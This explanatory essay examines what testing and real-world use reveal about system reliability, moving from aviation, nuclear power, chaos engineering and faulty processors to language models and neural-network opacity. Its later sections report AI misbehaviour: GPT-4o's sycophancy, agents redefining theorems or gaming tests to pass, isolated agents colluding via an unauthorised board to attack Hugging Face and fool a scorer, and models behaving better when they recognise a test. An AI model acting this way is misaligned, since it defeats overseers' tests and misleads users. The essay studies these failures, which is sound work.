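The evidence about deaths is much weaker. Waymo puts fatal crashes and serious injuries in the same category, so its comparison doesn't show the rate of deaths alone. At the national rate that the RAND researchers used, human drivers would have caused only about three deaths in 271 million miles. Even a record of no deaths would only roughly meet the researchers' standard, which requires 275 million miles without a death. A single death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. It is reasonable to expect that cars with so few serious crashes will also have fewer fatal ones, but that is an inference from one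 kind of crash to another.

The national rate is not quite the right comparison either, because it includes driving on freeways and country roads. Waymo leaves freeways out of its figures for human drivers, and its cities get little snow. Its record also covers two generations of the driving system, while the formula assumes that the system doesn't change. If an update introduces a new fault, the miles driven before the update provide no evidence about that fault.

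*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes eight incidents involving closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November 2026, then three more on 9 November, when Waymo's taxis drove into an active construction zone. Nobody was hurt. California banned the cars from its freeways, and Waymo stopped using freeways nationwide. It also issued two recalls of all 4,488 of its vehicles on the same day, one over the closed lanes and the other because the cars didn't always stay stopped when a police officer signalled them to. Hundreds of millions of miles on city streets had shown that the cars rarely hurt people there, but not how they would handle closed lanes on a freeway.

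### Whether a test resembles real use

A test is informative only if it resembles real use in the ways that matter. Downer calls the difficulty of knowing whether it does the "problem of relevance".

His example is the FAA's test of whether a jet engine can survive sucking in birds. Engineers run the engine at full power and fire dead birds into it from a cannon. They use freshly killed birds because frozen ones lose moisture when they thaw. Experts have argued for years about which species to use, how many birds and how fast to fire them. In January 2009 a flock of Canada geese disabled both engines of US Airways Flight 1549 just after take-off from New York, and the pilots landed in the Hudson River. The geese were heavier than the birds the engines had to withstand in tests.

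The same accident shows what can go wrong when engineers rely on backup parts to justify a very low failure rate. Suppose they test a pump and show that it fails at most once in 100,000 hours, which takes 100 pumps about four months. If an aircraft has two pumps and needs only one, and they fail independently, both will fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours. Downer explains that regulators' formal calculations use this reasoning to get from practicable tests to one-in-a-billion claims. But some causes, such as contaminated fluid, can stop both pumps. If just one pump failure in a thousand has a shared cause like this, which is very hard to rule out, both pumps will fail about once in 100 million hours. That is a hundred times as often as the engineers calculated, and ten times as often as the standard allows.

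Some engineers and historians think that doubts about testing are overdone. Downer quotes the historian Edward Constant's remark that "most of our stuff works most of the time", and cites Walter Vincenti, who argued that engineers care more about getting useful results than about being certain. Downer accepts this for most technology. A slightly unrealistic test is good enough for a pump that is allowed to fail once in 100,000 hours. But he argues that for a system allowed to fail only once in a billion hours, even a small doubt about the test is larger than the chance of failure that engineers are trying to establish.

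### The aviation paradox

If that is right, nobody should be able to predict that a new airliner will be extremely reliable. Yet regulators do, and the aircraft's record after many years of flying usually confirms their prediction. Downer calls this the aviation paradox.

He argues that regulators base their predictions on how earlier aircraft have performed in service, rather than on the tests. They check that the changes in the new model won't make it less reliable, then assume that it will be about as reliable as its predecessors. This works because manufacturers change so little, which he calls design stability. They have been refining the same basic kind of aircraft for almost 70 years. Electronic flight controls and composite materials promised to save a great deal of weight and fuel, but manufacturers waited to adopt them until air forces had used both for decades.

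Design stability explains how regulators can predict that an aircraft will be reliable, but not how it became reliable. Downer explains that by "recursive practice", a term he borrows from Constant. After an accident or a near miss, investigators look for the cause, sometimes for years, and manufacturers correct the design. The lessons are often very specific, such as the right shape for a window, so they remain useful only if the next aircraft is much like the last. Rare problems also take a great many flights to appear, so learning from failures requires a large fleet as well as a stable design.

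A good service record can show that an aircraft's systems are very reliable taken together, but not that engineers calculated the failure rate for each one correctly. The standard of one failure in a billion hours came partly from service experience. Regulators started from a historical rate of about one serious accident per million flying hours and attributed a tenth of those accidents to failures of aircraft systems. They then divided the resulting rate, one in ten million hours, among roughly a hundred dangerous kinds of failure. By the formula, testing the combined rate takes 30 million hours without such an accident, which 1,000 aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year would complete in ten years. Testing the rate for one system would take the same fleet a thousand years.

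### Concorde and nuclear reactors

Downer argues that aviation experts have learned how reliable one kind of aircraft is, but haven't found a general method for predicting reliability. He supports this with Concorde, the supersonic airliner that flew from 1976 to 2003. It needed a new wing shape, unusual landing gear, heat-resistant alloys and a nose that moved so the pilots could see the runway. The 14 Concordes that entered service made only about 50,000 flights, with one fatal crash, near Paris in July 2000. Downer concludes that Concorde was at least ten times less reliable than ordinary airliners and that regulators should not have approved it.

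One crash is weak evidence for such an exact comparison. With one accident in 50,000 flights, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one in 9,000 to one in 2 million. Still, an aircraft that crashes once in a million flights would have only about a 5% chance of crashing in its first 50,000, so Downer is probably right that Concorde was less safe. But Concorde had gone 24 years without a fatal accident before that July, and its record was too short to show the difference until near the end of its service.

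Nuclear reactors have the same problem on a larger scale. According to Downer, even if all of the about 400 reactors operating in 2011 had run without an accident since the start of the nuclear age, they would have needed at least ten times as many hours to demonstrate the reliability the US regulator requires. Reactors also differ from each other far more than airliners do. There are several basic types, each with several generations, and builders adapt each plant to local risks such as floods and earthquakes. The regulator therefore has to rely on tests and models, and Downer expects reactors to be less reliable than the calculations imply. He suggests governments should study and prepare for serious meltdowns, which they have tended to treat as too unlikely to plan for.

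He goes a little too far in saying that experience can't test the calculations at all, because a record too short to confirm a low failure rate may be long enough to refute it. On his generous assumption, 400 reactors would have run for about 23,000 reactor-years by 2011. If each had a one in 100,000 chance of melting down in a year, we would expect about 0.23 meltdowns. In fact, one core had partly melted at Three Mile Island, one had been destroyed at Chernobyl and three had melted at Fukushima. The industry can reply that Chernobyl's design was unlike most others, and Downer notes that nuclear experts made this kind of argument after both Chernobyl and Fukushima. But the same reasoning makes years of safe operation at one plant weak evidence about the others.

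Some lessons carry over between reactors. The operators at Three Mile Island, for example, could have learned from the stuck valve at Davis-Besse. A country also has some control over how stable its designs are, since it could build many copies of one reactor. That would help it learn from mistakes, but it would still need decades to collect enough experience to support a claim that the failure rate is very low.

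### What counts as a small change

The Boeing 787's lithium-ion batteries provide some support for Downer's view. They were of a kind that was new to airliners and had little service history. Boeing had used tests and analysis to predict that one would give off smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours. The prediction was badly wrong. In January 2013 two of the batteries failed within ten days, when the whole fleet had flown fewer than 100,000 hours. If Boeing's figure had been right, the chance of two such failures in that many hours would have been about one in 20,000.

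Downer's account may still give tests and calculations too little credit. Before regulators can treat a new aircraft as a slightly altered old one, someone has to show that the alterations are harmless, and until the aircraft flies, testing and calculation are often the only way to do that. Engineers also leave generous margins. If a wing can bear much more than the greatest load anyone expects, the prediction that it won't break can be right even if the estimate of the load is poor. Margins don't help with kinds of failure nobody has considered, but they may explain part of the record that Downer attributes to experience.

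Downer developed the argument in his book *Rational Accidents* (2024), whose title is now his term for what he had called epistemic accidents. *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, an article drawn from the same work, describes a "march of nines". To build something that works 99.99% of the time, engineers have to allow for events that happen once in 10,000 hours; for 99.999%, once in 100,000 hours, and so on. At each step the events become more obscure, and it is more likely that nobody has thought to test for one of them.

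Downer also describes how design stability can break down. Regulators can demand closer scrutiny of new designs than of light modifications, but they can't define exactly what a light modification is, and companies have a lot of money at stake in the distinction. The Boeing 737 MAX was a modified version of an aircraft with an enormous service record. Boeing gave it larger engines and added software that could repeatedly push the nose down based on readings from one faulty sensor. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Downer attributes those crashes to avoidable design mistakes, not to the kind of false belief that careful engineers can't help having.

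In January 2024 a panel blew out of another 737 MAX in flight, apparently because workers had left out the bolts that should have held it. Downer found this more worrying than an obscure failure would have been. He warns against drawing large conclusions from a few cases, but he thinks the incident fits reports that Boeing's managers had become less willing to pay for caution. Earlier 737s had flown safely for decades with the bolts fitted, so their record was no guide to the safety of an aircraft without them.

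## Studying deployed systems as they behave in use

A service record is mostly a count of failures. People can learn more from a system in use by deliberately breaking parts of it, comparing thousands of copies, or reading what it produces. These methods have revealed much that designers didn't know, although some of it could have been found before deployment. They are better at showing what a system does than why it does it.

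### Breaking things on purpose

Netflix runs on thousands of rented servers, any of which may fail at any time. Its engineers tried to write software that would keep working when a server failed, but they couldn't be sure it would until one did. Netflix (2011) compared this to owning a spare tyre. A driver may not know whether the spare has air in it, or remember how to fit it, and could find out by puncturing a tyre in the driveway every Sunday. Doing that to a car would be expensive, but making a rented server fail on purpose costs almost nothing.

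Chaos Monkey, which Arbesman gave as an example of tinkering, is a Netflix program that deliberately causes failures in the company's live system. Ariel Tseitlin, a director at Netflix, explained in ACM Queue in 2013 that every hour it checks the list of running services and shuts down machines at random. Teams can change the odds for their own service or opt out. The program runs only in business hours, when engineers are there to respond. Tseitlin thought that nobody could yet analyse such a large system well enough to prove it would survive every failure, and that ordinary tests caught many faults but not enough. Netflix still tried each new program of this kind in a test environment first.

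Basiri, Behnam and colleagues (2017), in *Chaos Engineering*, turned the practice into an experimental method. They cite a study that traced 92% of catastrophic failures to bad handling of errors that weren't themselves fatal. Programmers tend to test what happens when everything works, so the code that deals with errors gets little exercise. *Principles of Chaos Engineering*, a public statement of the method's rules, sets out four steps:

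1. Choose a measurement that shows whether the system is working normally.
2. Predict that it will stay normal in both a control group and an experimental group.
3. Introduce a realistic fault, such as a crashed server or a broken connection.
4. Look for a difference between the groups.

The rules also tell engineers to experiment on live traffic, repeat the experiments automatically and limit the harm to customers.

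Netflix's main measurement is the number of videos that people start each second. *Automating chaos experiments in production* (Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of the bookmark service, which remembers where a viewer stopped watching. If it fails, people should still be able to watch, though they will lose their place. To check this, the company's platform puts a random 1% of users in a control group and another 1% in an experimental group, and gives each group its own small set of servers. It makes every request to the bookmark service fail for the experimental group. If those users start fewer videos than the control group, the engineers were wrong about the service. The platform stops an experiment that hurts too many people, and all the experiments together may affect no more than 5% of the traffic in a region.

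In one experiment, the platform delayed a service's replies by about 900 milliseconds. The program waiting for them could do only a limited number of things at once, and waiting soon took up all of its capacity, so it refused new work. Its engineers had set a time limit much longer than almost any reply needed, and they fixed the problem by shortening it, although neither the time limit nor the capacity was faulty by itself.

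Because users are assigned to the groups at random, a clear difference between the groups is good evidence that the fault caused it. But an experiment tests only the fault that the engineers introduced. In one experiment, Netflix made a service return errors, and the rest of the system kept working. In a later incident, all of that service's machines disappeared from the directory that other programs use to find them, which the experiment hadn't covered.

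Faults that affect few customers are also hard to detect. If one brand of television accounts for one in 1,000 video starts and a fault stops it from working, total starts would fall by only 0.1%. With 10,000 starts in each group, chance alone would typically make the totals differ by about 1.4%. The engineers would need about 8 million starts in each group for the drop to be twice the typical random difference. They could count errors instead, but a single broken device that keeps retrying can produce enough errors to look like a general failure.

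The engineers also found some inconsistent time limits without running any experiments. To choose which faults to introduce, they had built a tool that showed the settings of many services on one screen, and they noticed the inconsistencies there. This knowledge came from the design, and they could have had it earlier.

Basiri, Behnam and their co-authors justify experimenting on real customers by saying that Netflix can't reproduce its whole system in a laboratory, and that simulated customers would behave differently from real ones. This is Simon's point about the outer environment. But practice may be more cautious than the rules. *Let it be Chaos in the Plumbing!* (2025), a review of writing on the method, found surprisingly few sources that discussed running experiments in production. The caution is reasonable, because faults can spread. Netflix engineers admit in O'Reilly's *Minimize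 Blast Radius* that some of their experiments affected more users than they intended and that they had to stop them in a hurry. They also point out that the Chernobyl disaster began with a test of backup power.

### Faults that only a fleet reveals

In 2021, Google engineers reported that some of their processors occasionally got calculations wrong without any sign of error. In *Cores that don't count*, Govindaraju et al. (2021) attribute this partly to ever smaller and more elaborate circuits. (A core is one of the processing units on a chip.) According to a summary by kevins981 (2021), *#18 Cores that don't count*, the engineers noticed the problem after a harmless code change made servers use certain instructions more often, and a small number of machines began to produce wrong results.

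SRE Weekly's *Issue #273* highlights a strange case from the paper. A faulty core encrypted data incorrectly but could still decrypt its own output, so a test that did both on that core would have found nothing wrong. Decrypting the data on any other core produced gibberish.

These were defects in individual chips. Slashdot reports that they didn't come from the chips' designs and that the manufacturers' tests missed them. A design describes what every copy is supposed to be like, so someone could understand it perfectly and still not know which copies were defective. Proofs about software can't show this either, because they assume the processor works correctly.

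Google found a few bad cores per several thousand machines. Reid (2021), in notes on the paper, says Facebook reported a similar rate, though it isn't clear whether the companies were counting cores or whole processors. Alibaba Cloud later examined more than a million processors and found about 3.6 in 10,000 faulty. If four in 10,000 machines were faulty, a laboratory with 100 machines would have only a 4% chance of having at least one faulty machine, and it would need about 7,500 machines for a 95% chance. A company with a million machines would have about 400 faulty ones.

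Fleet observation finds faults by comparing machines. If 999 machines give one answer and the thousandth gives another, the fault is probably in the thousandth. But comparison doesn't reveal the cause, and the Google team said it could infer little about root causes because it lacked the chip makers' detailed knowledge and testing equipment. The published rates also leave out faults the tests missed. Google's detector found more bad cores over time, and the team couldn't tell whether the faults were becoming more common or the detector was improving.

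Engineers have started to plan for such errors. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), who study ways to detect these errors in computations, write that microprocessors are "no longer entirely reliable". Manufacturers can also use what they learn from the fleet to improve their tests and catch more bad chips before anyone uses them.

### Studying machines like animals

In *Machine behaviour* (2019), Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues proposed a science that would study intelligent machines much as zoologists study animals. They named Simon as a forerunner. They complained that the people who study these machines are mostly their builders, who usually check whether a machine does its job. Few builders have training in designing behavioural experiments or drawing conclusions from a population.

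Rahwan and colleagues borrowed a framework from Nikolaas Tinbergen, who shared a Nobel Prize for founding the study of animal behaviour. Tinbergen asked four questions about any behaviour, and an answer to one doesn't replace an answer to another. A bird may sing as it does both because it learned the song and because of its species' history. Rahwan and colleagues illustrate three of the questions with automated trading, and the example extends easily to the fourth. Suppose a trading program sells heavily just before the market closes each day.

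| Question | A possible answer | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism: what triggers the behaviour? | The program cuts its holdings as closing time approaches | The code, or trials with artificial prices |
| Development: how did this program acquire it? | In training, it lost money when prices changed overnight | Training records |
| Function: what keeps the behaviour in use? | Firms that sold early lost less, and rivals copied them | Comparisons between firms |
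| Evolution: what did the program inherit? | Programmers adapted an older one that had to hold nothing overnight | Earlier versions |

Someone with only the code could answer the first question and perhaps part of the last, but couldn't tell why half the market used similar programs or what would happen when they all sold at once. Trading programs respond to each other faster than any person can, and they have contributed to flash crashes, in which prices collapse within minutes. Rahwan and colleagues therefore want researchers to study groups of machines, and mixed groups of machines and people, as well as single machines.

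The paper is mainly a plan for research, so it doesn't show how well the approach works. Explanations of what a behavior is for are especially easy to make up. The explanation in the table is plausible, but it is also plausible that firms copied a successful rival without knowing which of its behaviors mattered. Researchers have an advantage over zoologists because they can often rerun an old version of a program with the behavior removed, if its owner lets them.

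### What language models do in conversation

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, has studied what values the model expresses when people use it. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) started with 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025. They removed those that were mainly about facts, which left 308,210. To protect users' privacy, no person read the conversations. Claude identified the values, which the researchers defined as any consideration about what is good or important that seemed to guide a reply. For example, if a user complained about a job and Claude suggested reshaping the role, the value might be "personal agency".

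The study found 3,307 different values in Claude's responses. The most common were helpfulness, in 23.4% of the conversations, and professionalism, in 22.9%. "Healthy boundaries" was unusually common in relationship advice, as was "historical accuracy" in discussions of controversial events. Claude strongly supported the user's values in 28.2% of conversations. It strongly resisted them in 3.0%, mostly when people asked for something harmful or against the rules.

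These results are largely what Anthropic was trying to achieve, so the study was probably most useful for finding rare behaviour. The researchers also found values such as "dominance" and "amorality", most of them in about 0.01% of conversations, or roughly 30. They reported these to Anthropic's safety teams as possible cases of users getting round the model's training. A test of 1,000 typical conversations would have a 90% chance of missing something that rare.

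Inferring values from words is the weak part of this research. Huang and colleagues write that conversations alone can't fully reveal underlying values, and that Claude may be inclined to see helpfulness in its own replies. People checked a sample of the labels and agreed with 98.8% of them, but a reader can agree that a reply sounds honest without knowing what produced it. When a user expressed a value and Claude replied supportively, Claude expressed the same value about a fifth of the time, and the researchers couldn't tell whether that was tact or flattery.

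They also say that the method needs real conversations, so it can't replace tests before release. Some of its findings could guide those tests. For example, a company that knows people ask its model for relationship advice can write test questions about relationships.

### An update that flattered people

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

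OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a fairly frank account of the causes. The update combined several training changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One of them rewarded the model for replies that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI thinks that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that users' ratings probably favoured agreeable answers.

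The company had looked at the update in several ways before release:

- Its automated tests gave good results, but none of those used to decide on a release measured sycophancy.
- It ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users try the new version and the company compares their reactions with those of other users. They seemed to like it.
- Expert testers spent time talking to the model, and some said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

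OpenAI released the update because the measurements were good and the experts' doubts were based only on impressions. The programmer Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was trusting the tests over the experts.

The experts had noticed something before release, so this case doesn't prove that only deployment can reveal how a model behaves. The A/B test was an observation of real people using the model, and it failed because it measured whether they liked the replies. People often like flattery, so adding more users to the same test would have given the same wrong answer with greater confidence. OpenAI's researchers were already working on related problems before release, and the company has since added tests for sycophancy to its pre-release checks.

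OpenAI did learn from use how much people had come to rely on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it said had been less common a year earlier. Nobody could have found that by examining the model. Feedback loops have also continued to surprise the company. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites OpenAI's *Where the Goblins Came From*, an April 2026 account of a loop that left several models fixated on creatures.

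### How AI agents influence each other

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task largely by itself, for instance by writing and running code. Companies now run many agents together, and Anthropic says it is still very uncertain how they interact at scale. Two incidents in 2026 suggested that agents can pick up bad behaviour from each other. Both happened in research or testing, but nobody had planned the behaviour.

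The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents that were supposed to prove mathematical conjectures. One discovered that it could redefine the symbols in a theorem so that an unproved statement became trivially true, and the checker would accept the result. The platform saved every accepted proof in a shared library, where other agents looked for useful techniques. The group soon "solved" all 34 of its remaining problems.

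The second incident involved agents that OpenAI was testing. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had communicated through an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models.

The incident alone can't show how much the posts on the message board changed the agents that read them. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. The agents that read the posts may therefore have already been worse than the others.

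To tell whether agents are influenced by what they see or were already inclined to act that way, an experimenter has to control what each agent sees. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, did this in 17 controlled experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems, each with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. Their instructions were not to write code aimed at the tests, and to stop and report a problem if they couldn't complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if its program passed the faulty test, for instance by returning the wrong answer that the test required.

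Some agents could also open a record of their teammates' work, with each program marked as accepted or rejected. Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, which gave these results:

| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| A record of honest work only | 4% |
| A cheat marked as accepted | 94% |
| A cheat marked as accepted, then reversed after an audit | 68% |
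| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, and almost always rejected | 34% |

The rows come from different experiments, so small differences between them mean little. The large ones are hard to explain away.

Agents also cheated without a bad example to follow. In teams whose records were still empty, 33% cheated in the first round. Vaid traced this to a sentence telling them that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of 68 agents working alone with that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with four of 68 team agents that had an empty record and no such sentence.

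Warnings from an honest agent helped, but their timing mattered. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the record didn't show whether a teammate's cheat had been accepted, compared with 82% if it marked the cheat as accepted.

Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheating agent in each network. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the next round to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. That comparison is weaker evidence of influence than it looks, because neighbours working on the same tempting problem might cheat for the same reason. The experiments that changed only a label are better evidence. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

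The behavior also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat 84 times and reported the faulty test every time. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming tasks, so the results don't show how often cheating starts or spreads in ordinary work. But they show that testing agents one at a time can miss a serious problem, and that a developer can look for it in a laboratory before release.

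### Effects without explanations

The objection that all this work finds correlations and not mechanisms applies only partly to the randomised experiments. Netflix and Vaid decided who would experience a change, so they can say that it caused the difference, even if they can't say how. The objection applies more fully to the study of Claude's values, which only observed what went together.

But without knowing the mechanism, it is hard to predict what would happen if something else changed. Vaid considers whether agents copy the cheat because they take the word "accepted" as permission or because the record shows them a method that works. The effect of the labels supports the first explanation. Many agents also copied rejected cheats, which supports the second. If permission matters, managers should be careful about what they approve, but if the method matters, they should delete the cheat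 from the record. Agents often mentioned the approval in their written reasoning, but Vaid notes that such reasoning can leave out the real causes. More experiments would help, and evidence from inside the models might too.

### Subjects that change during the study

A zoologist can usually assume that rabbits will behave much the same next year, but Netflix engineers change their live system hundreds of times a day. Basiri, Behnam and their co-authors accept that an experiment's result becomes less trustworthy as the system changes. Their solution is to keep repeating the experiment automatically, which works when each run takes few resources and the question stays the same.

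Language models are harder to study in use because they are replaced so often. The study of Claude's values covered one week and mostly one model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic has since replaced several times. Vaid's figures from November 2026 may soon be out of date too. In December, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covered a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models were far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. The methods should stay useful for longer than the figures, since anyone with access can run the same faulty tests on a new model.

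### Who can look

Access is a problem for most of these methods. Rahwan and colleagues noted that outsiders can often see only what goes into a commercial system and what comes out. Anthropic published its list of values and how often each occurred, but not the conversations Claude labelled, so outsiders can't check the labels. Netflix published its graph of video starts without a scale on the vertical axis. Even Google, with all its machines, lacked information it needed from chip makers.

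There are usually decent reasons for the secrecy, especially users' privacy, but it means that much of the evidence about deployed systems comes from the companies that sell them. OpenAI's account of its mistake shows that these companies can be candid, but they also choose what to publish. Vaid's experiments are easier for outsiders to check, because anyone can pay to use the same models.

### When a system recognises a test

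Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars with software that recognised the official emissions test and reduced pollution while the test ran. Researchers at West Virginia University helped expose the scheme by measuring the exhaust on ordinary roads. Someone at Volkswagen wrote that software deliberately, but a language model might learn to do something similar without anyone intending it, because tests often look different from real requests. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents responded to being scored, since METR found that they had worked together on ways to fool the automated scorer.

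If a model recognises a fraction q of its tests and always behaves well in those, and f is its failure rate the rest of the time, the tests will show a failure rate of

(1 − q) × f

If a model fails 10% of the time in real use but recognises nine in ten tests and passes those, it would fail only 1% of tests. More tests of the same kind would narrow the margin of error around that figure but would not bring it closer to 10%.

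Models may behave better when they recognise a test, which is one of the better arguments for watching systems in use, as the researchers did with the cars. Watching them in use doesn't fully solve the problem, because a model could also mistake a real request for a test and behave unusually well. If a model does worse in use than in tests, that doesn't prove it recognised the tests, since real users may be asking for harder things. Researchers can check by giving the model the same requests twice, worded once like a test and once like ordinary use.

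## What the makers of a neural network know before they run it

The people who train a neural network have its complete design. They wrote the training code and could record every step of the arithmetic. Before anyone uses a language model, they can often forecast how well it will predict text on average, but even with all this information they are much worse at forecasting which tasks it will manage or how it will behave.

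### Grown, not built

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, called one chapter of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) "Grown, Not Crafted". They were contrasting AI models with software that people write by hand. With a neural network, people choose some things and training determines the rest:

| Part of the system | What sets it | What the makers know before training |
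|---|---|---|
| Architecture (the layout of the stages and the number of weights) | Engineers | Everything |
| Training data | Engineers, who select and filter it | Where it came from, but nobody has read it all |
| Objective (the measure of error) | Engineers | Everything |
| Learning rule (how an error changes the weights) | Engineers | Everything |
| Final weights | Training | Almost nothing about any particular weight |
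| Procedures that the weights carry out | Training | Very little |

The makers do not fully know even the training data. A large model may train on trillions of words, and a person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need about 7,600 years to read one trillion.

In *Why does gradient descent matter?*, a supplement on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares give a strong version of the claim. (Gradient descent is the usual learning rule.) They say the code that engineers can read only adjusts the weights, and the AI is the result of those adjustments. Experts know many tricks for training better models, but very little about how those models work inside. Yudkowsky and Soares think this explains why some engineers are indignant when they hear that nobody understands what goes on inside an AI. The engineers take it to mean that nobody understands the training process, which they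 know well.

Another supplement, *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, compares modern AI models with Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue's builders knew what every number in it meant. Yudkowsky and Soares think researchers understand modern AI models less than a thousandth as well, though they admit they didn't calculate the figure. The comparison is fair about the meaning of the numbers, but even Deep Blue's builders had to run it to find out which move it would make.

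Few experts claim to fully understand modern models. In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz said recent advances had "resolved" the problem of AI models whose logic nobody could see. Neel Nanda, who runs an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, replied that almost any researcher in the field should have known this was false. The programmer John Carmack, who had signed the statement, later called it "clearly incorrect".

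Sean Trott writes in *Is ChatGPT "grown, not made"?* that people know what they train language models to do, how training changes the weights, and what arithmetic turns an input into an output. He says they don't know why learning to predict words gives a model other abilities, such as keeping track of what a character in a story knows, or how the weights produce those abilities. Trott imagines engineers who train a machine made of cogs and levers to puff out exhaust in certain patterns, and are surprised to find that it has also learned to drive.

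Martin Wattenberg, who studies language models at Harvard, compares training to gardening in Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*. A gardener can water and weed, "but how on earth does that tomato plant work?" The comparison fits the kind of control engineers have over a network, but they have more access to it than a gardener has to a plant. A gardener can't read off the state of every cell, save a copy of the plant partway through its growth, or grow it again from the same start with one thing changed. Engineers can do all of this with a network if they have enough computing power. Trott's reservation is that the metaphor doesn't convey what people don't understand, or why.

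### Kinds of opacity

Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*, gives three reasons why people can't see how an algorithm works. A company or government may keep it secret, people may lack the technical skill to read it, or it may be hard to follow because of how machine learning works and the scale at which people use it. A company can end secrecy by publishing a model's weights, and people can learn to program, but neither helps an expert who has full access and still can't follow the network. Complaints about commercial models are often about secrecy. Trott doesn't know ChatGPT's weights or all the details of its training, but he assumes that OpenAI's employees do.

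In *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, Stein and Raidl (2026) distinguish two things that an expert with full access may fail to understand: why a trained network gives the answers it does (prediction opacity) and how training produced that network (learning opacity).

People can know where a system's numbers came from without being able to follow how those numbers produce an answer, and vice versa. Suppose a spam filter stores how often each of a million words appears in spam. Anyone can see where each number came from, but the filter's classification of a long email may combine thousands of small contributions, too many for a person to follow. A network with two weights has the opposite problem. Its answers are easy to work out by hand, but if nobody recorded the order of its training examples, it may be impossible to explain why the weights ended up with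 those values.

### Why training is hard to follow

Stein and Raidl attribute learning opacity to features that training shares with complex systems in nature. Training is sensitive to the starting weights, involves feedback, and depends on the data and their order.

In a 2015 experiment, a network failed to learn with one method of choosing random starting weights but learned with another that differed only in one number. In an earlier experiment, the choice of method changed the error rate by as much as 12 percentage points. Stein and Raidl say there are few principled guidelines for this choice, and that engineers often have to guess.

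But the 2015 experiment is really a success for theory. If each unit in a network adds up n weighted inputs, and the weights are random with an average of zero and a variance of v, each stage multiplies the average square of the signal by about n × v. Setting v to 1/n therefore keeps the signal steady. Many networks also replace negative sums with zero, which halves the average square at every stage. After 30 stages, the size of the signal has shrunk to

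(1/2)^(30/2) ≈ 1/33,000

and the network can hardly learn. Doubling the variance to 2/n cancels the loss. The 2015 team worked this out on paper and confirmed it on a 30-stage network. The outcome was very sensitive to the starting weights, but engineers could calculate the right setting in advance.

Feedback arises because the right change to one weight depends on all the others. The simplest two-stage network multiplies its input by a weight a and then by a weight b. Suppose it should return its input unchanged, so that a × b should equal 1, and the error is ½(ab − 1)². Gradient descent then changes a by the rule

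new a = a − η × (ab − 1) × b

where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps. The change in a depends on b, and the change in b likewise depends on a. If both start near zero, they barely move at first and then speed each other up.

Researchers usually can't solve such equations for a network with billions of weights, so they run experiments instead. Stein and Raidl point out that these experiments have the usual weaknesses, such as designs that favour the result the researchers want. Feedback doesn't always rule out a solution, though. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Jamie Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) describes exact solutions for idealised networks of this multiplying kind with many stages. Those networks learn the strongest patterns in their data first, and more realistic networks often learn simple patterns before complicated ones too.

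The effects of data are harder to anticipate. In one experiment, researchers calculated a change to a single training image that was too slight for people to see but altered the network's answers on 16 of 30 test images. The order of the data can matter too. Stein and Raidl describe a network that learned to classify shapes better or worse depending on whether, and for how long, it trained on simple ones such as squares and circles before harder ones. The interpretability researcher Naomi Saphra says in Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* that giving a language model a simple task early in training is "poison when you try to scale up".

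Stein and Raidl conclude that sensitivity and feedback are so basic to how networks learn that removing them would change the learning itself, so some opacity may be irreducible. This doesn't quite follow, because people can understand the effects of something without removing it. The logistic map, for example, is sensitive to its starting value, but mathematicians can still calculate its long-run average.

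Stein and Raidl's conclusion is most plausible for the exact weights, since nobody knows how to find the values of billions of weights without training the network or doing something about as laborious. It is less plausible for broader features of the trained network. Jamie Simon and his co-authors cite experiments in which image generators with quite different architectures produced nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. Stein and Raidl themselves suggest that researchers might make progress by finding the right level of detail.

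Sensitivity to the random start can help researchers. Saphra compares many training runs that differ only in that start. If an internal structure and a behaviour keep appearing together, they are probably linked. This pattern across runs is much stronger evidence than one finished model can provide. But companies rarely release the intermediate versions of a large model, and even more rarely release several runs.

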